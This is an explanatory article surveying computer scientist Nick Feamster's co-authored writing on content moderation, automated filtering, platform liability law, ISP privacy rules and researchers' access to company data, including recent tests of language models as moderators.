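# Nick Feamster's co-authored writing on AI and technology policy

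## Feamster's policy work: his posts, his co-authors and the laws at issue

Nick Feamster is a computer scientist at the University of Chicago who studies how the internet behaves, mainly by measuring it, and has written about internet policy since at least 2015. He has asked what internet providers can learn about their customers, how fast home connections really are, whether software can find unlawful posts, and who should be able to check the decisions of companies such as Facebook. He wrote much of this with students, law professors, the head of a startup lobby and, in at least two cases, employees of companies with a stake in the subject.

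Feamster earned his doctorate at MIT in 2005, taught at Georgia Tech and then moved to Princeton. There he became acting director of the Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), which brings computer scientists together with people who study law and government. In 2019 he moved to the University of Chicago as Neubauer Professor of Computer Science. He is also faculty director of research at the university's Data Science Institute, according to his department, UChicago CS. In industry, he wrote the search company Looksmart's first web crawler and helped design the security firm Damballa's first algorithm for detecting botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers.

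Feamster first became known for his work on spam. Early filters scanned the text of a message for words like "offer", and spammers got around them by misspelling the words or hiding them in images. At Georgia Tech, as his department recounts in *Security, Online Speech, and A Better Web For All*, Feamster looked instead at network traffic, where people sending bulk advertisements produce a different pattern from ordinary correspondents. His group later tried the same approach on disinformation websites, looking for odd hosting arrangements and badly configured security, and he was optimistic about it ("the same tricks for detecting unwanted messages work"). The technique doesn't depend on what a message means, which helps reconcile his optimism here with his doubts about software that must tell hate speech from parody.

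Feamster has also worked on getting messages past state censors by hiding them in innocent-looking internet traffic. In other research, he put measuring tools in people's homes. He describes his method as finding the right question and then building "the system to get the data". He writes on his own page that the results often bear on policy, and that he works regularly with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, and with the City of Chicago.

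### Where the writing appeared

Most of the posts appeared on Freedom to Tinker, the CITP blog, and Feamster usually tied them to a recent or upcoming event. The earliest one listed there, from 2015, explained why the FCC's new rules on net neutrality (the principle that a provider should not favor some traffic over others) would not necessarily speed up Netflix. *SESTA May Encourage the Adoption of Broken Automated Filtering Technologies* appeared in September 2017, the day before a Senate hearing on the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act. He wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Online Content Moderation* the day after speaking at a workshop in Berlin in March 2018. Three weeks later, on the day Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook testified before the Senate, he proposed a data clearinghouse, an independent body that would decide which researchers get company data. He wrote these posts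 quickly and without peer review, for readers who may soon have to vote or advise on an issue.

Other outlets have reprinted several of his posts. CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure, has carried his work since 2016, which brought it to people who run networks. VOX-Pol, a European network of researchers on online extremism, republished the Berlin post.

Other venues are more formal. A filing with the FCC becomes part of the record that the agency must consider before it adopts a rule. Feamster has also testified to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and in early 2018 to a New Jersey State Assembly committee that was considering three net neutrality bills. Engstrom and Feamster (2017) assessed whether the law should require platforms to filter for copyright infringement in *The Limits of Filtering*, a report for Engine, an advocacy and research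 group that supports technology startups. Evan Engstrom was Engine's executive director, and the startups it supports would have had to pay for the filters.

Feamster's academic papers come out more slowly than his posts and contain the data. The computer science bibliography dblp lists well over a hundred, most of them purely technical, but some address policy questions. In 2020, Feamster and Jason Livingood of the cable company Comcast wrote about how to measure internet speed. For *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021), Matias, Hounsel and Feamster had volunteers post 477 computer-generated ads to test how Facebook and Google enforced their political advertising rules. Since moving to Chicago, Feamster has written more with lawyers. Genevieve Lakier, a scholar of free speech law, joined him and eight others on a 2024 study, led by Brennan Schaffner, of platforms'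 content moderation policies. Two other law professors, Lior Strahilevitz and Jens Frankenreiter, worked with him on papers led by Van Hong Tran in 2024 and 2025 about compliance with California's consumer privacy act.

His writing on generative AI is part of his later policy work and is closely related to content moderation. A 2025 paper by Lan Gao, Feamster and four colleagues covers the content rules of generative AI products and users' experience of them. The newest joint piece, *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), examines what 40 popular social media platforms tell their users about AI-made posts.

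| Date | Authors | Venue | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Feamster | CITP blog | Would SESTA push platforms toward unreliable filters? |
| 2017 | Engstrom and Feamster | Engine report | Should copyright law require filtering? |
| March 2018 | Feamster | CITP blog, VOX-Pol | What can AI do in content moderation, and who can check it? |
| April 2018 | Feamster | CITP blog, CircleID | Who should decide which researchers get company data? |
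| 2020 | Feamster and Livingood | *Communications of the ACM* | How should one measure internet speed? |
| 2021 | Matias and colleagues | Academic paper | Do Facebook and Google apply their political ad rules correctly? |
| 2024 | Schaffner and colleagues | CHI conference | What is in platforms' moderation policies? |
| 2024, 2025 | Tran and colleagues | CHI conference | Do companies comply with California's privacy act? |
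| 2025 | Gao and colleagues | USENIX Security conference | What content rules do generative AI products have? |
| 2026 | Gao and colleagues | CHI conference | How do platforms govern AI-generated content? |

### Who wrote what

Feamster's author page on the CITP blog includes other people's opinions as well as his own. Some of the posts are joint. For example, six people signed the announcement of IoT Inspector, a tool that shows people what their household devices send over the internet. The page also includes posts that a colleague wrote alone.

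The clearest case concerns SB-327, a 2018 California bill on the security of internet-connected devices. *Thoughts on California’s Proposed Connected Device Privacy Bill (SB-327)* is listed under Feamster's name, but its first line credits Noah Apthorpe, then a doctoral student at Princeton. Apthorpe welcomed the bill's aim but looked for ways a manufacturer could comply and still sell an insecure product. One clause accepted a preset password if it was unique to each device. A company could satisfy that by using 1, 2, 3 and so on as passwords, which an attacker could easily guess. (In 2015 the router maker TP-LINK had shipped unique Wi-Fi passwords derived from each router's hardware address, which anyone observing the router's traffic could work out.) Another clause let a manufacturer make the user set up new credentials at first login. Apthorpe pointed out that an attacker might log in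 first, because many people never open their home router's administrative page.

He also had two complaints about the bill's scope. Its definition of a connected device covered laptops, phones and servers, though its promoters presented it as a law for smart household goods. It also excused manufacturers from responsibility for software that a user adds, but did not specify who is responsible for software that other companies install before the sale, as happens with most Android phones. Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill that September, and it was due to take effect on January 1, 2020, according to *California Passes New Connected Device Cybersecurity Law* in Advertising Law Updates.

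The criticisms are Apthorpe's, since the post names no other author. Feamster probably agrees with some of them, because he and Apthorpe have written more than a dozen papers together and the post uses "we" throughout. But "we" in a blog post may mean a research group, a pair of friends or nobody in particular, so it is weaker evidence of who holds these views than the single named author.

The same care applies to the campaign around the Engine report. An op-ed in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, warned that mandatory filtering would "deeply harm startups, users, and creators alike", but the author's note names only Engstrom. Feamster should answer for the report, which bears his name, but not for the op-ed.

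There is better evidence than the listing for Feamster's authorship of the main solo posts. The Berlin post mentions earlier work by "Evan Engstrom and I", and VOX-Pol reprinted the post under Feamster's byline. The clearinghouse proposal appears under his own account at CircleID. The New Jersey post is a first-person account of testifying. The evidence for the SESTA post is weaker. It opens without another writer's name and continues the argument of the Engine report, but the attribution depends mostly on the author page.

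Joint papers raise a different difficulty, since nobody outside the team can tell which author pressed for which sentence. Feamster is the sixth of nine authors on the 2026 study. Another, Kurt Thomas, works at Google, which paid for the research and owns YouTube, one of the 40 platforms studied. Skeptics can check the findings, which come from 431 passages on public web pages that the team collected between April and June 2025 and released as a dataset. Just over two-thirds of the platforms said explicitly how they govern AI-generated content, and most of those were extending existing rules. The policy recommendations are a matter of judgment, so the funding deserves more thought there, although Gao and colleagues ask for more regulation of platforms, which is not an obvious thing for a platform company to fund.

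### The laws behind the arguments

Nearly all the writing on content moderation concerns safe harbors, the legal rules that protect a platform from liability for what its users post. The United States has two relevant safe harbors, which work differently.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 broadly protects platforms from liability for what their users post. If a user posts a defamatory accusation on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook, even if Facebook knew about the post. Feamster writes that the law's express goals are economic development and free expression. SESTA proposed an exception for content related to sex trafficking, and Congress enacted a version of it in April 2018. Feamster worried that the exception would indirectly encourage platforms to install automated filters, however poor, because they might be liable for content they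 missed.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 limits platforms' liability for their users' copyright infringement, which Section 230 does not cover. Its safe harbor protects a platform from damages if, among other things, the platform removes infringing material once it knows of it, typically after a notice from the copyright owner. Platforms have no general duty to look for infringement. Some representatives of the copyright industry wanted Congress to add one by making filtering a condition of the safe harbor, and Engstrom and Feamster assessed that proposal.

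European law in 2018 resembled the DMCA more than Section 230, but applied to unlawful content of every kind. Under Articles 12 to 15 of the eCommerce Directive of 2000, a hosting company was not liable for material it did not know to be illegal, provided it acted promptly once it found out, and governments could not impose a general obligation to monitor. The Digital Services Act has since replaced those articles. It keeps the liability shield and the monitoring ban, and adds duties that have applied in full since February 2024. Platforms must give users reasons when they remove a post and a way to complain, and the largest must submit to independent audits and open some data to outside researchers. Several of the questions Feamster brought back from Berlin, such as how users find out why a post came down and what they can do about it, now have at least a legal answer in Europe. For copyright,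 however, a separate directive of 2019 makes content-sharing services liable for unlicensed uploads unless they have made "best efforts" to keep out works that rights holders have identified to them, which in practice is hard to do without filters.

Gao and colleagues point to the Digital Services Act as one model for official guidelines on AI-generated content. They also want legislators to settle who owns such content and who may profit from it. They suspect that few of the platforms they studied had rules on ownership because copyright law is unclear.

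Feamster's writing on internet providers involves a separate branch of law. The FCC's 2015 Open Internet Order, which set the net neutrality rules discussed in his Netflix post, placed broadband companies in the same legal category as telephone companies, which have a statutory duty to protect customer information. In October 2016 the commission spelled out that duty for broadband providers, which would need a customer's opt-in consent before using or sharing sensitive information, including browsing history, for purposes such as advertising.

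People already disagreed about how much internet providers could see. Peter Swire, a law professor, argued in a working paper that their view was limited because people use many devices and connections, encryption was spreading, and more users were turning to virtual private networks, which hide traffic from the provider. Feamster discussed the paper in a 2016 post called *What Your ISP (Probably) Knows About You*.

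The rule's consent requirements never took effect. In March 2017 both houses of Congress voted to cancel the rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority overturn a recent regulation, and President Trump signed the resolution in April. The act also barred the FCC from reissuing the rule in substantially the same form without new legislation. In his post on the repeal, republished by CircleID, Feamster wrote that several computer scientists, including him, had helped shape aspects of the rule. His next post on the blog discussed what better measurement could do for privacy.

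## Automated filtering: what software can detect and what the law can demand

Under the DMCA, a copyright owner who finds 50 copies of a song on a website generally has to report all 50. Music and film companies complained that this work was endless because users could repost the song as soon as it came down. By 2016 some of them wanted "notice and staydown", which would require a website that received one notice to find every other copy of the work and keep new ones off. Nobody can check every upload by hand against every past notice, so this proposal would in effect have legally required websites to run filters, as would the proposal to make filtering a condition of the safe harbor.

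Engstrom and Feamster opposed that duty in *The Limits of Filtering*. The conclusion is unsurprising, given Engine's interest in sparing startups the cost. The technical chapters are more useful because they explain each kind of filter in enough detail for a reader to check the argument.

### Three ways to recognize a file

The simplest filter searches a file's metadata, such as its title, artist and length. This is quick and works for any kind of media, but metadata is often wrong, users can easily change it, and unrelated works share titles. When Warner Bros. searched the file-hosting site Hotfile for the 2009 film *The Box*, it also demanded the removal of files labeled "The Box That Changed Britain".

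Hash matching uses a mathematical function to turn a file's entire contents into a short code, perhaps 256 bits long, and looks for that code in a list made from known infringing files. Two different files almost never produce the same code. But any change to a file produces a completely different code, so a user can defeat the filter by saving a song in another format or trimming a fraction of a second. Engstrom and Feamster call hash filters "prone to false identifications" in their introduction but call hashes "effectively perfect identifiers" in their technical chapter. The technical chapter is right, because hash matching rarely picks out the wrong file, though it misses many infringing ones.

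Fingerprinting compares what a person would hear or see. Most of the products are proprietary, so Engstrom and Feamster studied Echoprint, an open-source audio tool used by Spotify. Echoprint reduces the echo in a recording, divides the sound into eight frequency bands, and records when each beat or musical note begins. The lengths of time between these starting points become the fingerprint, which can survive a change of file format. To identify a 30-second clip, the software looks up about 800 codes in an index of known songs and counts how many each song shares with the clip. It reports a match only if one song scores well above all the others.

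A live performance or a sped-up recording can change those gaps. Encryption defeats both hash matching and fingerprinting because the filter can't read the contents. An audio tool can't recognize a photograph, and in 2017 the authors knew of no fingerprinting tool for software or architectural designs. Filters also need rights holders to supply the material to match against. The file host 4shared had installed a version of Echoprint, but several large industry groups refused to supply fingerprints.

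Echoprint's designers tested it on a database of 30 million audio files and found error rates of 1 to 2 percent. Engstrom and Feamster compared this with spam filtering, where email providers would not accept a false positive rate above about 0.1 percent. The comparison is shaky because Echoprint's figure combines naming the wrong song, missing a song that is in the database and matching a song that isn't, and missing a song doesn't remove anyone's lawful upload. Feamster's CITP post on SESTA later gave the limit for spam as 0.01 percent, without explaining the difference. Engine's lawyer, Rives (2020), cited the Echoprint figure to a Senate subcommittee in *Is the DMCA's Notice-and-Takedown System Working in the 21st Century?* as a false positive rate of 1 to 2 percent, but the test doesn't show that Echoprint wrongly flags that share of lawful recordings.

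### What a filtering duty would cost, and for whom

The European Commission estimated that a small company could license a filter for less than €900 a month. Engstrom and Feamster traced the figure to Audible Magic, a company that sells filters, and found that the price applied only to audio filtering for sites hosting fewer than 5,000 songs a month. Medium-sized file-hosting companies reported paying $10,000 to $50,000 a month. SoundCloud spent over €5 million building a filter and needed seven full-time employees to maintain it. Some sites had little infringing material to catch. Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site for creative projects, removed 78 projects over copyright complaints in 2015 but would probably have needed separate filters for images, sound and video.

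A mandate would also make the safe harbor less certain. A law that named a particular product would soon be out of date, so Congress would probably have to require a "reasonable" filter and leave juries to decide what that meant. A startup could go bankrupt before it learned whether its filter qualified. The video site Veoh went bankrupt even though it won its copyright case. Napster's filter stopped 99.4 percent of infringing material, but a judge required 100 percent, and the service shut down. Engstrom and Feamster concluded that filters may help some companies that choose to use them, but Congress should not require them. They expected a mandate to have little effect on piracy, because many large platforms already had filters and most pirate sites were abroad.

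Rives attached the report to her testimony in June 2020 and repeated much of its argument, with a newer figure of over $100 million for the cost of YouTube's filter, Content ID. The Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for copyright owners, had a good answer to the argument about cost. It pointed out in *Senators and Creators Say Notice and Takedown System is Broken* that Congress could put stricter duties on Google and Facebook and spare small companies. It added that Google funds Engine. The funding doesn't make Engine's figures wrong, but figures about startups are a poor defense of the current rules for Google.

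Rights holders also replied that filters already work at scale. At the same hearing, the composer Kerry Muzzey testified that Content ID had helped him find more than 110,000 videos that used his music without permission, including advertisements for hotels and car dealerships. He still had trouble getting them removed. An uploader could file a counter-notice claiming fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, and Muzzey then had 10 to 14 days to bring a federal lawsuit. His is only one account and doesn't count the filter's mistakes, but it is hard to reconcile with the report's claim that filters are "unlikely to be effective" against infringement. It is much more consistent with another of the report's points, that software can find a piece of music but can't determine whether someone was allowed to use it.

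### From copyright to other speech

In 2017 and 2018 Feamster extended that point to hate speech, incitement and sex trafficking. He distinguishes finding copies of something a person has already judged unlawful from judging a new post, which requires software to work out what the post means. Success against spam doesn't show that software can do this, because the best spam filters came to rely on how messages were sent. Whether a post is unlawful also depends on the country and the circumstances, not only on what it means. He argues that if the law punishes platforms for unlawful posts they miss, they will use filters that misjudge what posts mean or whether they are lawful, and lawful posts will be removed too.

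In the SESTA post, Feamster thought people posting illegal material would be as inventive as spammers, who had padded their messages with Shakespeare to get past filters. Coercion matters a great deal in a trafficking law, but matching could not detect it, because a willing adult and a trafficking victim could post the same advertisement word for word. One letter to Congress had said that any startup could get cheap computing power, artificial intelligence and filtering software. Feamster replied that this "vastly overstates the current state of the art". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued in *Overreliance on Automated Filters Would Push Victims Off of the Internet* that SESTA would make companies trust filters more than ever. It thought a letter from the software company Oracle endorsing the bill had revealed this.

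Feamster discussed the international problem in his CITP post from Berlin the following March. Nazi propaganda is illegal in Germany, and insulting the king is illegal in Spain, so he concluded that each jurisdiction would need its own classifier. Language also changes. People sometimes adopt a slur used against them, and a filter that looks for the word will then flag the people it should protect.

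"There will likely always be a human in the loop," Feamster wrote. Software would sort posts and set priorities, and people would make the difficult decisions. *The Turn to Artificial Intelligence in Governing Communication Online* (Gollatz, Beer and Katzenbach, 2018) reported a strong consensus at the workshop that moderation would need both people and software "in the foreseeable future", a shorter time frame than Feamster's "likely always".

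In a later television interview on WTTW's Chicago Tonight, Feamster said that platforms receive hundreds of millions of posts a day, so if a law requires them to moderate content, "the approach must be automated". Even Facebook's tens of thousands of moderators could not look at everything. He gave Facebook some credit for trying, according to UChicago CS's *Prof. Nick Feamster Discusses Facebook Content Moderation on Chicago Tonight*, and said that Twitter and YouTube were doing "basically nothing" to vet content. His view here is compatible with his earlier position, though it seems to contradict it, if software selects the suspicious posts and people check those. Whether this is practical depends on how many posts the software selects.

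### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a platform receives 100 million posts a day, of which 0.1 percent, or 100,000, are unlawful. Its classifier catches 95 percent of the unlawful posts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the lawful ones. Every day it flags 95,000 unlawful posts and 999,000 lawful ones. Because there are so many more lawful posts, about 91 percent of its flags are wrong, even though it classifies about 99 percent of all posts correctly.

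| Share of lawful posts wrongly flagged | Lawful posts flagged per day | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999,000 | about 91% |
| 0.1% | 99,900 | about 51% |
| 0.01% | 9,990 | about 10% |

The lower two rates are the limits Feamster gave for spam in 2017. Even at 0.1 percent, about half of the flags would be wrong.

On the same numbers, a platform whose moderators each make 1,000 decisions a day would need 100,000 moderators to read every post, but only about 1,100 to check the flags from the worst classifier in the table. Facebook could afford 1,100 moderators, but a startup couldn't. Moderators also need time to check flags, so a law that demanded removal within minutes would make this kind of review unworkable. The share of flags that are wrong depends on which posts the classifier examines. If it examines only posts that users have reported, and a tenth of those are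 unlawful, then only about 9 percent of its flags are wrong.

Feamster and five colleagues faced this problem when they tried to identify disinformation websites that pose as news outlets. *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features* (Hounsel, Holland and colleagues, 2020) uses 33 features of a site's domain name, security certificate and hosting. For example, disinformation sites more often used cheap consumer registrars, the companies that sell domain names, while real news sites tended to have registered their names long ago. Much of this information is available before a site publishes anything, and some of it is expensive to fake.

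The researchers trained a classifier on about 550 sites of each of three kinds: disinformation, authentic news and everything else. On this collection, its area under the curve for disinformation was 0.95, which means it would rank a random disinformation site above a random site of another kind about 95 percent of the time.

Hounsel and colleagues then ran the classifier for five days on 1,326,151 new websites. From the sites that had appeared on Twitter, they picked 100 that it had labeled disinformation and checked them by hand. Only about five were disinformation sites, a precision of 0.05. One reason was that such sites are rare on the internet but made up a third of the training data. The researchers also suspected that the training data was out of date, or that the classifier had learned the wrong patterns from it, since only about 34 percent of the disinformation sites in it were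 still active, compared with all of the news sites.

They considered the precision good enough to make deployment plausible, because a person could quickly dismiss the false alarms and the pilot found two disinformation sites that nobody had publicly reported. That is reasonable for an investigator looking for leads, but a platform that automatically blocked the flagged sites would have been wrong 19 times out of 20. The pilot gives reason to temper Feamster's optimism about catching disinformation with the methods that caught spam.

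### Language models as moderators

When Feamster wrote these posts, changing a classifier's rules usually meant retraining it on thousands of new examples. A large language model can instead work from a written policy. A platform can give it the German rules for German users and the Spanish rules for Spanish users, so the claim that each country needs its own classifier is out of date. How well models apply these rules is less clear.

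Dave Willner, who worked on Facebook's earliest content policies and later led trust and safety at OpenAI, said in a 2024 talk at Harvard that he expected AI models to moderate content better than people, according to the version published by Iyer (2024) in *Transcript*. At Facebook, he recalled, 12 employees with a year's experience had independently decided which images to report as child sexual abuse, and they agreed only about 40 percent of the time. When Facebook outsourced nudity moderation to India, moderators told to remove sexually explicit pictures took down photographs of people kissing. People get tired and stop consulting the rules, while a model can reread the policy for every post and cite the clause it applied. Willner was working on moderation models himself, and his examples are recollections rather than published experiments. But they do expose a weakness in Feamster's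 position, because human review helps only if the reviewer makes better decisions than the software.

Tests by Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) were less encouraging about the models. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, they asked four models to judge posts by one criterion at a time. On a collection of online comments with ordinary labels, which mix several criteria, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 caught 92 percent of the unsafe comments, with 76 percent accuracy overall. When told to flag only offensive wording and disregard mild, joking or quoted uses, it caught 94 percent of the comments that deserved a flag, but its accuracy fell to 63 percent because it flagged many comments that didn't. When asked only about harmful intent, it caught a third of the harmful comments. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key, which came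 from another model's scores and agreed with labels adapted from an existing dataset only 70 to 86 percent of the time, depending on the criterion.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested Feamster's example of the reclaimed slur. They ran 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labeled by at least five members of the community concerned, through four systems built for moderation and four general-purpose models. None reliably agreed with the community's judgment, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Giving a model explicit definitions changed its explanations more than its decisions, which suggests that writing a better policy may not fix moderation. The labelers had an advantage, however, because the researchers told them to assume that each post's author belonged to the community. Platforms often don't know this, and Willner cites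 reclaimed slurs as a case where a rule is easy to agree on but hard to apply.

The general-purpose models in that study, including GPT-4o, date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.2 as well. So there is good evidence that Feamster's worry about context still applied to models newer than the classifiers he was writing about, but not that it will always apply. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) does describe a permanent limit, arguing that AI "can only look backward" because it learns from past language. This seems too strong, because a platform can tell a model about last week's slang, and human moderators have to learn it too.

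### The TAKE IT DOWN Act as a test

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The FTC enforces these duties.

The Act requires platforms to find copies, which software does well. Hash matching finds identical files with very few false positives, and the Act doesn't require platforms to screen new uploads with a classifier. Cropping the picture would defeat a simple hash, so victims may have to report altered copies themselves. Congress kept the duty to find copies within the technical limits that Engstrom and Feamster described.

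The first decision is harder, because a picture doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to its publication. A platform has two days to find out. It risks a penalty if it wrongly leaves the image up, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith. The Act also has no counter-notice procedure like the one Muzzey complained about. Feamster had heard in Berlin how campaigns of complaints can silence groups such as the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority from Myanmar, because platforms tend to remove content before checking the complaint. The same could happen under the Act, even with perfect matching software. Finding out how often it does would require examining the requests and the removed images, which the platforms hold.

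## Platform secrecy and researchers' access to company data

Feamster had complained about this kind of secrecy in his March 2018 CITP post from Berlin, writing that "everything is under lock and key." Researchers who studied spam could collect it themselves or ask an internet provider for a sample. With content moderation, only the platforms had the removed posts and knew which classifiers they used, what features of a post those classifiers examined and how the final decision was made.

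One of his examples was a shared database of hashes. In 2017 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube formed the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members pooled the hashes of unwanted files so that each could find copies on its own site. Feamster could find little about the database beyond a few company blog posts. Accurate matching would not correct a wrong entry. If one member listed a journalist's footage of an attack, the others could remove every exact copy, and the journalist would have no obvious way to get the entry deleted. Startups outside the forum couldn't use the database, although new laws might make them liable for the same files.

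He asked how users learn of a removal and challenge it, who trains the algorithms and with what data, and who gets to examine the models. He also asked whether platforms should have the last word, since they sometimes have a financial interest in suppressing speech.

Feamster thought outsiders could measure some of this. Jillian York, a free expression campaigner, ran a site where users could report takedowns, but its data depended on who chose to report. Feamster suggested automating the work for a single forum or topic, starting from something like Politwoops, which records tweets that politicians delete. Such a tool would save copies of public posts and check later which had been deleted. It would be hard to tell whether the platform or the author had deleted a post, and the tool would miss anything that a filter blocked before publication.

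### What the published rules reveal

Platforms do publish their rules, and Feamster later joined a study of how much a reader can learn from them. *Community Guidelines Make this the Best Party on the Internet* (Schaffner, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) covers the 43 platforms on a list of the top 200 websites that hosted users' content and were mainly in English, including Facebook, Wikipedia, Pornhub and the Washington Post. Between May and July 2023, the researchers' software collected 8,514 pages containing keywords about copyright, harmful speech or misleading content. The team then read the text and labeled each relevant passage by its purpose, such as defining what the platform bans or explaining how to appeal. They found relevant policy on only 1,302 of the pages.

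Just 21 of the 43 platforms defined anything they moderate. The others gave examples or appealed to shared values, as Tumblr did in its advertising policy on hate and harassment: "Our users, as decent human beings, don't like that kind of thing." Of the 34 platforms with community guidelines, only 12 linked to them from the front page. About 75 percent of the passages on appeals concerned copyright, for which the DMCA sets a procedure, and only 9 percent concerned harmful speech. Seventeen platforms covered every component the researchers considered necessary, from the reasons for the rules to the means of appeal.

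The researchers concluded that users rarely have any recourse outside copyright. That goes a little beyond their evidence. They counted passages, which can underestimate other forms of recourse because one sentence can grant an appeal against every kind of removal, while the DMCA procedure takes pages to explain. They also collected the text before the Digital Services Act's complaint rules applied in full.

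As Schaffner and colleagues acknowledge, published rules may differ from what a platform does. According to one passage they collected, from a LinkedIn blog post, automated defenses made 99.6 percent of some 66 million removals in the first half of 2021. These figures don't show how many of the removals were mistakes. Arjun Bhagoji, one of the study's two lead authors, said in UChicago Computer Science's *Decoding Content Moderation* that it was hard even to find out which companies really use machine learning, a step that has to come before any audit of how well it works. He had begun comparing one platform's moderation tools with its stated policies.

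The study recommends that platforms put their policies in standard places, and perhaps in a machine-readable form, so that regulators can check many policies against the law. Checking whether a platform follows its own policies would still require data about its decisions.

### Working for a company or with one

In April 2018 Feamster described how researchers get data from companies in *Is It Time for an Data Sharing Clearinghouse for Internet Researchers?* Some take a job at the company, as he had done at AT&T, at Verisign, which runs the .com registry, and at Damballa. Employees see data that nobody else has, but they can't freely choose their problems or publish results that hurt the company. Which companies hold the data also influences what the whole field studies. In the 2000s, when AT&T and Sprint had research labs with privileged data, papers about the internet's backbone multiplied.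 By 2018 the data was at Google and Facebook, and data-center networks were the fashionable subject.

Other researchers stay at a university and work with a company. Feamster had often done this too, usually by testing an idea on a small dataset of his own and then pitching it to a company with more data. He quoted an internet operator's advice: "Show Internet operators you can do something useful, and they'll give you data."

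Cooperating with a company to get data works for research on spam filters and botnet detection, because the company wants them as much as the researcher does. It works much less well for a study of whether Facebook affects elections, or of how well a platform moderates content. A company that fears the results can refuse the data or insist on reviewing the paper before publication. If it cooperates, readers may suspect that the researchers slanted their findings in return for access, even when the work is sound. Clark and claffy (2021), in *Challenges in measuring the Internet for the public Interest*, describe the same problem with network operators. A company employee is often an author of the resulting paper, and other researchers can't get the data to repeat the analysis. Feamster's later papers with employees of Comcast and Google are open to the same suspicion of slanted findings.

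Companies' refusals to give researchers data probably do more damage than suspicion of the research they assist, because readers can give less weight to a paper that Facebook helped with but can't adjust for a study that never happened. If companies mostly approve projects whose results they expect to like, the published research will make them look better than they are, even if every researcher is honest.

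### Five criteria and the question of who decides

In 2016, when the FCC was writing its privacy rule for internet providers, Feamster feared that limits on sharing customer data would cut off researchers as well as advertisers. One of his projects had used the registrations of all .com names to identify criminals before they launched attacks, and another needed records of how much data individual customers used. He wanted the rule to exempt universities and research labs in a way that advertisers couldn't exploit.

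Feamster writes in the 2018 post that he submitted the proposed criteria for this exemption. In his earlier account, *The Effects of the Forthcoming FCC Privacy Rules on Internet Security* (CircleID, 2016), he credits "a group of us", so the criteria are better described as joint work.

Feamster doesn't apply the five criteria to content moderation. Suppose researchers ask Facebook for a random sample of 10,000 removed posts, with the reason for each removal and the result of any appeal, to estimate how many removals were mistakes. The left column below paraphrases the criteria, and the right column applies them to this request, an analysis that neither Feamster nor his co-signers made.

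| Criterion for sharing internet providers' data | Audit of removed posts |
|---|---|
| The research aims to promote the security, stability and reliability of networks | Fits badly, since removing a lawful joke doesn't make a network less reliable |
| Its goals do not include compromising privacy | Fits |
| Its benefits offset the privacy risks | Depends on the posts, some of which will be intimate or will name other people |
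| Researchers reduce the risks, with de-identified data where possible | Difficult, because a face or a story can identify someone without a name |
| The data adds value to the research | Fits, since outsiders have almost no other way to see removed posts |

The first criterion would need rewriting. It suited network research, and its narrowness helped to keep advertisers out. A broader criterion, such as public benefit, would allow the audit but would be much more open to dispute, because a political consultancy can also claim to benefit the public.

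The fourth criterion poses a practical problem because researchers can scramble an internet address and still count the traffic it sends, but they can't decide whether a post was hate speech without reading it. One solution would be to let the auditors read the posts on a secure system without taking copies.

Feamster admits that the FCC proposal did not settle who should make these judgments. Universities have review boards that assess the ethics of research, but not all research involves a university. He was writing just after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users from an academic's quiz app. The data collection had what he called "the veneer of 'research'", and Facebook had no strong reason to check whether the research was genuine. He therefore cited privacy as one argument for an outside reviewer, though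 others might have taken the scandal as a reason to stop sharing data.

He suggested a data clearinghouse, where researchers would propose studies and an independent third party would weigh the benefits and risks and choose which should go ahead. He spends only a couple of paragraphs on the idea, at the end of the post, and doesn't explain who would appoint and pay the reviewers, or what would happen if they approved a study and the company still refused. The last omission is the most serious, because he had just explained that companies withhold data when they may dislike the results.

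### What happened to Facebook's program

Feamster gave the example of Facebook, which had announced the day before his post that it would share data with independent researchers studying elections. He called this "an exciting step" and wondered whether it could become a model for other subjects.

The design answered several of his questions. Eight philanthropic organizations funded the grants. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an American nonprofit, recruited the reviewers, who chose the proposals "without input from Facebook", according to Social Science Space's *SSRC, Social Science One Name Social Media Research Grantees* (2019). Grantees needed ethics board approval and had to sign data access agreements. Social Science One, a new academic organization, worked with Facebook on the data. In April 2019, Facebook announced that the first grants would go to more than 60 researchers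 from 30 institutions in 11 countries (Schrage and Nayak, *First Grants Announced for Independent Research on Social Media’s Impact on Democracy*, 2019).

The data took longer to arrive. Facebook released another dataset that September, but the Hewlett Foundation, one of the funders, said in October that "technical and legal complexities" had kept researchers from getting data with the breadth and depth everyone had hoped for. The funders declined to extend their support, and the grant program was to wind down by the end of 2019. The Charles Koch Foundation, another supporter, said the project had "fallen short of its initial goals in certain respects". Social Science One and Facebook promised to continue providing data without the original funders.

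Hewlett's explanation doesn't accuse Facebook of bad faith, and privacy law may well have been a real obstacle. But the episode shows that independent reviewers can do little alone. The reviewers could decide which researchers deserved the data, while Facebook still controlled what those researchers received and when. Charitable funding kept Facebook from paying the people who judged the proposals, but it also made the program depend on its donors' patience.

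### Collecting data without the company

A reader commenting on Feamster's post asked whether researchers should run their own facilities for gathering data. Feamster was already doing something similar by taking measurements at the edge of the network. *IoT Inspector* (Huang, Apthorpe and colleagues, 2019), a paper he co-wrote, describes using ordinary people's computers to study smart televisions, cameras and other household devices.

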